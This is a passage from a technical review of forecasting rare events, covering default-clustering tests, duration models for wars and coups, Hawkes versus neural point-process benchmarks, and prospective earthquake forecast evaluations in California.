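*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and Kapadia, 2005) tests whether observed exposure is enough to explain the clustering of defaults. The test adds up the estimated default intensities of all surviving companies and divides the calendar into periods in which the total reaches a fixed amount, say 8. These periods are short in a recession and long in a boom. If defaults are independent once the intensities are known, the number in each period follows a Poisson distribution with mean 8, regardless of the state of the economy. Extra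 clustering would make the counts more variable than that. The test resembles the check described earlier for point processes.

Das and colleagues' draft used 241 defaults among 1,990 companies between 1987 and 2000. Dividing the data into periods with 8 expected defaults each would give only about 30 counts, so their variance would have to exceed the mean by nearly half before a standard test rejected independence at the 5% level. Some of the tests rejected the joint hypothesis that defaults were independent and the intensities were correct, but Das and colleagues found little evidence of extra clustering. They suspected that the intensities did not fully account for the business cycle, because industrial production and economic growth helped predict which periods would have more defaults than expected.

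A later version of the study, with Saita as a fourth author, reached a stronger conclusion. Duan's *Clustered Defaults* (2009) summarises that version as showing that the standard intensity model produces too little clustering of defaults. Duffie and colleagues cite the same tests and ask readers to treat their own results with caution, because their path model assumes that one default has no direct effect on another.

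Other researchers changed the intensities and got a different result. *Intersectorial default contagion* describes a 2010 study by Lando and Nielsen in which the same tests did not reject independence under another specification. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* also found no rejection after modifying the model and estimating the intensities out of sample. Either a feature missing from the intensities or a direct effect of one default on another can cause a rejection, so a rejection is weak evidence of contagion unless there is good reason to trust the intensities.

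Hidden factors are even harder to rule out. Suppose nobody can observe whether the economy is in a normal state, with an average of 2 defaults a month, or a bad one, with an average of 6. The two states are equally likely, and the current one lasts at least two months. After a month with 2 defaults, the best forecast for the next month is 2.6. After a month with 6 defaults, it is 5.7. Recent defaults predict further ones, as in a Hawkes process, although no default causes another.

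*Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) tests all three explanations together. It rejects the hypothesis that observed and hidden common factors account for all the correlation, and reports strong evidence of contagion. Once the model includes contagion, no significant clustering remains. *Financial Mathematics ’08* (2009) describes an early version of this work, which gave a probability distribution for the number of defaults in a year.

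To separate contagion from a hidden factor, the analyst has to assume how each behaves. In a self-exciting model, the default rate jumps at a default and then fades, while a hidden factor can also rise when nobody defaults. If the hidden factor can change as abruptly as the contagion effect, the two are hard to distinguish. The definitions also overlap. Schwenkler notes in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty* that economists have come to interpret frailty, the hidden factor, partly as contagion through information, in which investors see one company in trouble and become less willing to finance others.

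Contagion is harder to tell apart from a common factor in yearly totals. Mori (2026) compared two contagion models with a common-factor model on annual default counts. When the models treated years as independent, the common-factor model fitted best, especially for the years with the most defaults. This is consistent with the 2018 result, because annual counts can't show contagion that works within weeks.

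Exact dates are also difficult to model when many companies default on the same day. Duan cites a count of 24 railway companies that defaulted on 21 June 1970. In the standard intensity model, two companies never default at the same instant. An analyst who counts these defaults as 24 separate events will find much more clustering than one who treats linked companies as a single failure.

### Years of peace

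Researchers who study war often use a table with one row for each pair of countries in each year, labelled 1 if a conflict began and 0 otherwise. For a long time they usually fitted ordinary logistic regression to such tables. In *Taking Time Seriously*, Beck, Katz and Tucker (1998) warned that the rows are not independent and pointed out that these yearly yes/no data are identical to grouped duration data. Each row is one year in a spell of peace, and the probability of conflict in that row is a discrete hazard.

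An irrelevant feature can look important if a model leaves out how long peace has lasted. Suppose the yearly risk of conflict is 4% in the first five years after a war and 1% later, regardless of trade. Suppose also that trade takes time to recover, so that the first five years account for 80% of the low-trade rows but only 20% of the high-trade rows.

| | Low trade | High trade |
|---|---|---|
| First five years of peace | 4% | 4% |
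| Later years | 1% | 1% |
| All rows together | 3.4% | 1.6% |

In an ordinary logistic regression on trade alone, trade would appear to roughly halve the risk of war, but it has no effect among rows with the same number of years since the last war.

As a remedy, Beck and colleagues propose adding the time since the last event to the regression, either as a separate term for each year of peace or as a smooth curve. When they reanalysed a study by John Oneal and Bruce Russett this way, its finding that economic interdependence is associated with peace disappeared, but its finding that democracy inhibits conflict remained.

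The time term is useful for forecasting whatever its cause, but explaining it is harder. The risk of war may fall over time because peace builds trust, or because the most hostile pairs have already returned to war, so that the long spells of peace are mainly between peaceful pairs. The second explanation involves the hidden differences between units described earlier.

Using a separate term for each year of peace causes problems when wars are rare, because if no war began after a given length of peace, the coefficient for that length is minus infinity. *Back to the Future* (2017) recommends adding the time t, its square and its cube instead. This gives a smooth curve with three parameters, although the cubic can be unreliable for the longest spells of peace, where there are few rows to fit.

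Restarting the clock after each war also ignores how long the war lasted. *Every Story Has a Beginning, Middle, and an End* (2015) models the time until a civil conflict starts, its duration and the time until it recurs as linked processes, so information from one stage can improve forecasts of the next.

### Coups and countries that may be immune

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) covers changes of leadership that break a state's laws or conventions, for example through a coup or a rebellion. The most stable democracies may face no real risk of a coup, so the paper uses split-population models, another name for the mixture cure models described earlier.

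Their record contains 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, with monthly data for up to 168 countries. That is at most about 26,000 country-months, of which 0.17% contain a change. They fitted seven models, each built around a different theme, and combined the forecasts according to how accurate and how distinctive each model had been.

A logistic regression on the same country-months could also give a stable democracy a very low risk, using features such as wealth and past coups. The record gives little help in distinguishing a very low risk from none. For example, it is hard to tell from the record whether all 168 countries have the same constant risk, or half are immune and the other half have twice that risk.

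| | Same risk for all | Half immune |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of changes | 45 | 45 |
| Expected countries without any change | 129 | 133 |
| Six-month risk after 13 quiet years | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Six-month risk for a country that has had a change | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Chance alone would make the number of quiet countries vary by about five or six, so the difference between 129 and 133 is too small to detect. The forecasts differ more for countries that have already had a change, but a logistic regression can also learn that pattern if it includes past changes as a feature.

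Beger and colleagues made their forecasts in May 2014 for the following six months. During 2015, the forecasters issued new six-month forecasts every month, within two weeks of the start of each period (Ward and Beger, 2017). The periods overlap, so one coup can count as a success or a failure for up to six forecasts. Twelve monthly forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than twelve separate tests.

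### A million rows and two crises

Default records cover many companies but few crises. In the data of Duan and colleagues, 465 of the 945 defaults happened in five years, 2000–2002 and 2008–2009. Comparing the companies that defaulted in those years with those that did not helps to show which kinds of company are weakest, but researchers have to estimate the effect of a recession mostly from these two episodes. Duffie and colleagues note that reliable estimates in their model would require both many companies and many periods.

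In the forward-intensity model, high short-term interest rates are associated with fewer defaults in the next few months but more defaults two to three years later. Duan and colleagues suggest this could reflect the business cycle, because central banks raise rates during booms that later end. We can't tell from a record with two crises whether the same pattern would hold in a recession with a different cause.

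Researchers also choose their models after seeing the crises. Duan and colleagues added a term for government bailouts that begins in September 2008. The term makes their model fit that period better, but no forecaster could have included it in 2007. Choosing features raises a similar problem. Shumway found company size to be a strong predictor, Duffie and colleagues dropped it as insignificant, and Duan and colleagues found that large companies default less in the short run but more later. An analyst who tries many features on the whole record and then holds back the last ten years for testing has already used those years to choose the features.

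Historical databases can give a model information from after the forecast date in less obvious ways. Duan and colleagues lag company accounts by three months because companies publish them late. They object that Duffie and colleagues calculated each company's distance to default from its whole history, which "inappropriately peeked into the future". Duffie and colleagues also fill a gap in a company's debt figures only if the company reported debt both before and after it. A forecaster at the time would not have known whether another report was coming. Companies and statistical agencies may also revise figures years later, so a model tested on the revised figures can look better than it would have with the original ones.

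Whether and when an event occurred can depend on how it is defined. The 2,770 companies in Duffie and colleagues' data had 175 exits through bankruptcy but 497 defaults, which also include missed payments and forced debt exchanges. In Yemen, President Hadi resigned under rebel pressure in January 2015, withdrew the resignation a month later and then fled the country. The coding rules determine whether this counts as an irregular leadership change and, if so, when it happened. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) re-examined the team's Yemen forecasts, as the team does with notable hits and misses to improve its models. This may well improve the models, but the cases used to improve them can no longer be used to test them.

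Publishing forecasts in advance prevents this kind of hindsight, but the events are still rare. At the rate recorded for 2001–2014, a six-month forecast for the whole world would cover fewer than two irregular leadership changes on average, and collecting 100 would take about 29 years.

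## Point processes tested on recorded and future events

Point processes usually describe events that happen more often than coups, whose forecasts may take decades to test. California had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between August 2007 and August 2018, and seismologists had a forecast ready before each day began. Few of these earthquakes were large, so most of the evidence is about small and moderate ones. Outside seismology, tests mostly use recorded sequences of clicks, messages and medical events.

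### Hawkes and neural models on seven data sets

Many papers have reported that neural point processes beat Hawkes processes, and the margins were large in EasyTPP, a widely used benchmark from 2024. Mehrtens and colleagues traced most of this gap to the Hawkes models used in the comparisons, which had a constant background rate and exponential kernels. EasyTPP also fixed the kernels' decay rates instead of fitting them to the data.

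Mehrtens and colleagues let the background rate vary over time and built each kernel from straight-line segments, so they could fit its shape to the data. In some versions, an event could also lower the rate of later ones. The neural models were tuned slightly more than the Hawkes models (about 27 settings per standard data set, against 20), so extra tuning does not explain the Hawkes models' better results.

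Five of the data sets are standard in this field: taxi trips, user awards on the website Stack Overflow, retweets, Amazon reviews and clicks on the shopping site Taobao. The other two are medical. One contains the first diagnoses and deaths of about 500,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the other the treatments and procedures from about 84,000 intensive-care stays in the American database MIMIC-IV.

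The table shows the average log-likelihood of the next event's time and type. Higher is better, and a model that scores 0.1 higher than another assigned about 10% more probability density to the actual events, on geometric average. The "older neural" column shows the best of three well-known designs that use the softplus output described earlier.

| Data set | Simple Hawkes | Best Hawkes | Best older neural | Best neural |
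|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Stack Overflow | −2.38 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Retweets | −4.20 | −2.09 | −4.17 | −2.64 |
| Amazon | −2.13 | −0.12 | −2.05 | 0.65 |
| Taobao | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| UK Biobank | −12.51 | −12.28 | −12.80 | −12.21 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.66 |

The best Hawkes model matched or beat the older neural designs on every data set. It beat the best neural model on retweets, came within 0.1 of it on four other data sets, and trailed it by more than 0.1 on Amazon and MIMIC-IV.

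The better result on retweets deserves little weight because the timestamps in that data set are rounded, which can inflate a flexible model's likelihood. When Mehrtens and colleagues instead scored the probability of each recorded time unit, adding segments no longer helped. Adding segments still helped on Amazon, where the times are not rounded to a grid.

Even the simple Hawkes model came close to the older neural designs on most data sets, so the most likely explanation for the large gap in EasyTPP is a faulty baseline. On four of the five standard data sets, EasyTPP's Hawkes model predicted the next event's type correctly less often than always guessing the most common type would. On Taobao, for example, it was right 31.9% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the constant guess and 61.0% for the simple Hawkes model that Mehrtens and colleagues fitted. They could not reproduce EasyTPP's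 figures exactly because its public code does not include the Hawkes model.

The flexible curves mainly improved forecasts of when the next event would happen. Going from 10 to 400 segments raised the timing part of the log-likelihood by 0.9 to 1.6 on the retweet and Amazon data sets and left it about the same on the others. The extra segments did not improve forecasts of the event's type on any data set.

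Given the time of the next event in the MIMIC-IV hospital records, the best neural model predicted its type correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the best Hawkes model on this measure. The difference came mostly from events logged in the same minute as the previous one, which make up 41.6% of all events. The records don't give the order of events within a minute, so Mehrtens and colleagues spread them out at random. On the remaining events, the neural model and the best Hawkes model predicted types almost equally well, and the Hawkes model predicted timing better. The neural model seems to have learned which treatments staff log together, which helps little in forecasting when a patient will next need one.

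All these scores are for predicting the next event only, and in most of the data sets the next event always comes soon. UK Biobank most resembles the rare-event problem, because each diagnosis happens at most once per person. On that data set, the best Hawkes model scored only 0.07 worse than the best neural model.

### Forecasting several events ahead

A model that predicts the next event well may do badly over a longer series of events, because its errors build up. In *EVIL*, Berghaus (2026) compared forecasts of the next five events on the same five standard data sets. The paper's own method is a short program that a language model wrote and improved over 100 rounds. To predict the next gap between events, the program combines recent gaps with the average gap that follows events of the latest type.

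The table shows the timing error, a percentage that compares predicted and actual gaps and runs from 0 to 200. Lower is better.

| Method | Taxi | Taobao | Stack Overflow | Amazon | Retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkes process | 86.4 | 164.1 | 82.8 | 173.7 | 80.5 |
| Neural model trained on each data set | 89.5 | 124.3 | 100.6 | 81.3 | 106.6 |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 146.9 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
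| Short program, developed on simulated data | 69.7 | 121.3 | 86.4 | 57.9 | 92.3 |

The Hawkes process had the smallest errors on Stack Overflow and retweets and the largest on Taobao and Amazon. Although the short program was developed using only simulated sequences, it beat the neural model in the second row on all five data sets. On a second measure, which also counts wrong event types, that neural model did better than the program on Stack Overflow and Amazon. Berghaus took the rival methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps.

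Both measures score a single predicted sequence of the next five dates. They don't test whether a forecast of "10% within a week" is calibrated, and the short program gives no such probability. For a rare event, the probability that it will happen soon is usually more useful than a best guess at the date.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2025), in *Prediction of Clinical Complication Onset using Neural Point Processes*, applied six neural models to records of intensive-care patients. They turned abnormal readings into sequences of warning signs that could end in one of six complications, such as sepsis or cardiac arrest. The models forecast the next three events, which spanned about 6 hours on average, and the next six, which spanned about 12. No model was clearly best. The models predicted the next event's type, out of 34 types of warning sign, correctly between 20% and 41% of the time.

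This is weak evidence about whether point processes would make good alarms. Weerasekara and colleagues balanced the data so that about half the patients had the complication, but in practice only a small minority do. They also did not include a Hawkes process or a fixed-horizon classifier, so their results can't be compared with those of the intensive-care alarms described earlier.

### A flawed earthquake benchmark

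Research on neural models for earthquakes also suffered from a poor benchmark. In 2021, Ricky Chen, Brandon Amos and Maximilian Nickel released a data set of earthquakes around Japan from 1990 to 2020, and several later papers used it to show progress. Stockman and colleagues identify four faults in it:

- **A missing disaster.** The data leave out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period includes the magnitude-9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, Japan's largest on record, and most of its early aftershocks.
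- **Leakage from the future.** Chen and colleagues cut the record into month-long segments and assigned them alternately to training and testing. A model could therefore train on the aftershocks of an earthquake and then be tested on the weeks that led up to them.
- **Missing small earthquakes.** The data set is meant to start at magnitude 2.5, but from 2009 the source catalogue includes only earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 in this region.
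- **Weak competitors.** Neither the original paper nor its successors compared their models with a Hawkes process that uses both time and location, such as ETAS.

To measure the effect, Stockman and colleagues restored the missing period and split the data chronologically. The table shows each neural model's information gain over a constant-rate model.

| Version of the data | AutoSTPP | DeepSTPP | NSTPP |
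|---|---|---|---|
| As first released | 12.16 | 11.77 | 11.26 |
| Chronological split, with 2011 | 2.76 | 2.95 | 1.99 |

At least about three quarters of each gain disappeared. The experiment changed both the split and the period, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from leakage rather than the difficulty of forecasting the Tohoku sequence. Either way, the original scores didn't indicate how well the models would perform in use.

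### Five neural models against ETAS

Stockman and colleagues then built a new benchmark, EarthquakeNPP, from Californian catalogues that cover 1971 to 2021. Each test period comes after its training period. For the statewide catalogue, the test period runs from 2007 to January 2020 and includes 23,059 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. They chose five neural models whose designers had reported good results on earthquakes but had not compared the models with ETAS.

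None of the five neural models outperformed ETAS overall. The three that provide a likelihood had timing scores mostly similar to those of ETAS and sometimes slightly better, but ETAS forecast locations better in every catalogue. The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate. They fell behind after the largest earthquakes, including the magnitude-7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and the magnitude-7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019.

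Two design choices probably explain much of this. None of the neural models used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, whereas ETAS predicts far more aftershocks after a large one. DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP also used only the latest 20 earthquakes. On the busiest day in the statewide catalogue, which had 1,241 earthquakes, 20 consecutive earthquakes spanned about 23 minutes on average, so the main earthquake would soon have dropped out of these models' input.

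The benchmark is therefore good evidence against these five models but weaker evidence against neural networks in general. Stockman and colleagues mention two earlier neural models, one of which included magnitudes, that forecast times but not locations. Both did moderately better than a version of ETAS without locations.

The other two neural models, SMASH and DSTPP, do not provide a likelihood, but they can simulate future earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each day and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes was plausible under the forecast. A correct model should pass on about 95% of days. They also measured how evenly the actual counts were spread over the forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the worst possible result).

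| Catalogue | Days passed: ETAS | Days passed: SMASH | Days passed: DSTPP | Unevenness: ETAS | Unevenness: SMASH | Unevenness: DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| San Jacinto fault, first catalogue | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| San Jacinto fault, second catalogue | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
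| Salton Sea | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

ETAS passed on the most days in every catalogue, but DSTPP did better on the second measure in three of the five. The pass rate depends only on how often the count falls at the extremes of the forecast, while the second measure covers the whole range. In the other two catalogues, DSTPP failed too badly to be relied on.

ETAS, SMASH and DSTPP all forecast too few earthquakes on the busiest days. After the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the ETAS and SMASH forecasts took about a week to begin to recover, and the DSTPP forecasts stayed too low throughout the sequence.

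Stockman and colleagues could not run these tests on the other three neural models, because simulating thousands of futures with them was too slow. An agency that has to issue a new forecast every day would face the same problem.

### Forecasts fixed before the earthquakes

EarthquakeNPP keeps later data out of training, but the test earthquakes had already happened when researchers chose the models and settings. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international community of scientists, removes this advantage by testing forecasts on future earthquakes.

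*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how CSEP did this in California. Research groups handed their code to a testing centre, which ran it every day without their involvement. Each forecast started at midnight, covered the next 24 hours and used only earlier earthquakes. It gave the expected number of earthquakes for each magnitude step of 0.1 in each map cell 0.1 degrees wide. The groups could not update their models' parameters. One version of ETAS ran for the whole experiment with parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984.

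Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) evaluated earthquake forecasts for California in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts. The models included several versions of ETAS, another aftershock model called STEP, models without a fixed formula for triggering, and combinations of these. Most of the models started in October 2012, so they were not tested on the 2010 El Mayor–Cucapah sequence. The main analysis covers the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

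### Were the forecasts consistent with the earthquakes?

The simplest check compares a model's forecast of the total number of earthquakes with the number that happened. Nine of the 21 models were within about 20%. The Java version of STEP forecast 254 earthquakes in its period and 246 happened, while one version of ETAS forecast 678 and 579 happened.

Whether 579 is consistent with 678 depends on how much random variation the test allows. Under a Poisson distribution, the 95% range around 678 is about 627 to 729, so the model fails. But clustering makes earthquake totals more variable than that. With a variance of about four times the mean, as in the earlier Hawkes example, the model would pass.

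Bayona and colleagues ran both versions of the test. Only two of the 21 models passed the Poisson version, while 20 passed the version based on the negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation. The second version is more realistic but also easier to pass. The paper's abstract reports the negative binomial result, about 95%, whereas the preprint's abstract said that about one quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes. Although the forecasts were fixed before the earthquakes, the choice of which result to emphasise was evidently made afterwards.

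About 71% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' locations and about 95% with their magnitudes. Several versions of ETAS and STEP did well on location, as did some models without a fixed triggering formula.

A correct total can hide errors that cancel out, such as too many earthquakes forecast in quiet weeks and too few in active ones. Bayona and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts day by day. During two quiet weeks in January 2018, over 80% of the models gave ranges that included the actual count, but this was easy with a range of zero to one earthquake a day. In the two weeks after most of the larger events, over 80% of the models were again consistent with the daily counts. The exception was El Mayor–Cucapah, where every model forecast too few earthquakes for the first two days.

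Every model also forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four of the sequences began. Bayona and colleagues call this a major limitation of such models, but their sample is biased because they chose these days knowing that a large earthquake or swarm had struck. Even perfect probabilities look too low on days chosen this way, as in the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. The days after El Mayor–Cucapah are a fairer test, because forecasts for those days could take the main earthquake into account.

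One sequence, near Brawley in August 2012, was a swarm with no single main earthquake. The models treated it as an ordinary aftershock sequence and forecast that activity would fade over 15 days. Their forecast ranges included the actual counts after the first day, partly because all nine of the swarm's earthquakes above the magnitude threshold struck that day.

### Gains over a constant rate

A forecast can pass a consistency test by being vague, so a consistent forecast may still be of little use. Bayona and colleagues therefore compared the daily models with HKJ, a fixed map of earthquake rates. HKJ is a demanding standard because it already shows where earthquakes are common, and over 15 years it had outperformed the other fixed maps for California. A daily model has to improve on it mostly by forecasting when the rate is high.

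They measured the information gain for each grid cell that had at least one earthquake, so ten aftershocks in one cell counted once. This stops a single sequence from dominating the result, but it also gives models little credit for forecasting the number of aftershocks. According to the preprint, newer models and models calibrated on smaller earthquakes had the best relative results, but the study's supplementary material reports that the advantage of calibrating on earthquakes of magnitude 2 rather than 3 was not statistically significant.

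The supplementary material also shows how quickly data become scarce at higher magnitudes. The comparisons are split into periods because the models ran at different times.

| Period | Magnitude 3.95 or more | Magnitude 4.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to July 2016 | 131 | 7 |
| October 2016 to August 2018 | 38 | 6 |

Suppose one model's log gain over another varies from earthquake to earthquake with a standard deviation of 1. With 131 independent earthquakes, an average gain of about 0.17 would be statistically significant. A gain of that size is equivalent to giving the earthquakes a rate about 19% higher than the other model did. With seven earthquakes, the average gain would have to be about 0.9, equivalent to a rate two and a half times as high. Because earthquakes cluster, the gains would actually need to be larger than this. The experiment could therefore separate good models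 from bad ones for moderate earthquakes, but hardly at all for the large ones that cause most damage.

### A newer model and the Italian experiment

Serafini and Bayona (2026) compared the CSEP forecasts with those of UCERF3-ETAS, a newer model that combines aftershock triggering with a map of California's faults. The new model's forecast magnitudes were consistent overall with the observed ones, and the regions where it forecast large earthquakes fitted the observed seismicity. It had a positive information gain over the older models in most periods, but during swarms its gain was zero or negative against models with a component that does not assume a fixed triggering formula. This weakness is plausible because swarms do not follow the usual aftershock pattern.

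The comparison is not entirely even, because CSEP ran the older models live, while Serafini and Bayona ran UCERF3-ETAS on past data. In such a test, called pseudo-prospective, each day's forecast uses only earlier earthquakes, but the model's designers may have known about some of the test earthquakes when they built it.

Seismologists tested the calibration of three short-term models from CSEP's Italian experiment and two combinations of them. All five forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each grid cell over a week. Several were poorly calibrated, including some that discriminated well between active and quiet places. The weeks overlapped, so the forecasts were not independent tests.

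### Why a large gain can leave a small probability

The forecast from a model such as ETAS can rise a hundredfold after an earthquake and still give a low probability of a large one. The 597 California earthquakes in about 4,050 days average 0.147 a day. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, about one in a thousand would reach magnitude 6.95. That is one every 19 years, or a chance of about 1 in 6,800 on an average day.

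| Rate compared with the average | Log gain if the earthquake happens | Chance of magnitude 6.95 or more that day |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.015% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.15% |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 14% |

A forecaster who raises the rate a hundredfold at the right moment gets an excellent score, but no large earthquake follows on about 67 of every 68 such days. An emergency manager who evacuated a city at a probability of 1.5% would almost always do so unnecessarily. The same forecast might still justify cheaper steps, such as checking supplies or postponing work on a weakened building. These figures are for the whole region, and the chance near any one city is smaller.

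The average gain also comes mostly from small and moderate earthquakes, many of which are aftershocks. A model can score well by forecasting aftershocks without giving any warning of the large earthquake that precedes them. If that earthquake strikes after a quiet period, the forecast for that day is likely to be below average.

It takes a long time to check whether these small probabilities are right. If the forecast is 1.5% on each of 100 days, we would expect one or two large earthquakes. Even if the forecasts were perfect, there would be none more than a fifth of the time.

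### What tests on past and future events can establish

Retrospective tests are fast and can use large amounts of data. Researchers can compare any number of models on the same events, change one component at a time and find out why a model fails, as Mehrtens and colleagues did with their kernels. But they can also adjust the model, the data or the test until the results look good, often without noticing.

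A model's advantage on past earthquakes can disappear when it is tested on later ones. Seismologists had built hybrid models by multiplying HKJ's rates by factors derived from other forecasts, and some of these hybrids clearly beat HKJ on past earthquakes. In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) tested the hybrids on 40 later earthquakes, from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than HKJ, although a test on so few earthquakes could have missed a small improvement.

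Later earthquakes can't influence the forecasts in a prospective test, so the California results are the strongest evidence that established aftershock models can forecast the overall rate of moderate earthquakes over several years. The results don't show that ETAS is better than a modern neural model, because CSEP did not run one. They also can't show why one complete model beat another if the two differ in several ways.

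Prospective tests are also hard to keep going. System failures destroyed some of the California forecasts, and CSEP had to retire the original version of STEP because of a software licence. Serafini and colleagues have published the surviving forecasts so that researchers can compare new models with them, but these comparisons still test the new models on past data. A research group that submitted a neural model today would have to wait until about 2038 for another 597 earthquakes at California's recent rate, and only about six of them would reach magnitude 5.95.
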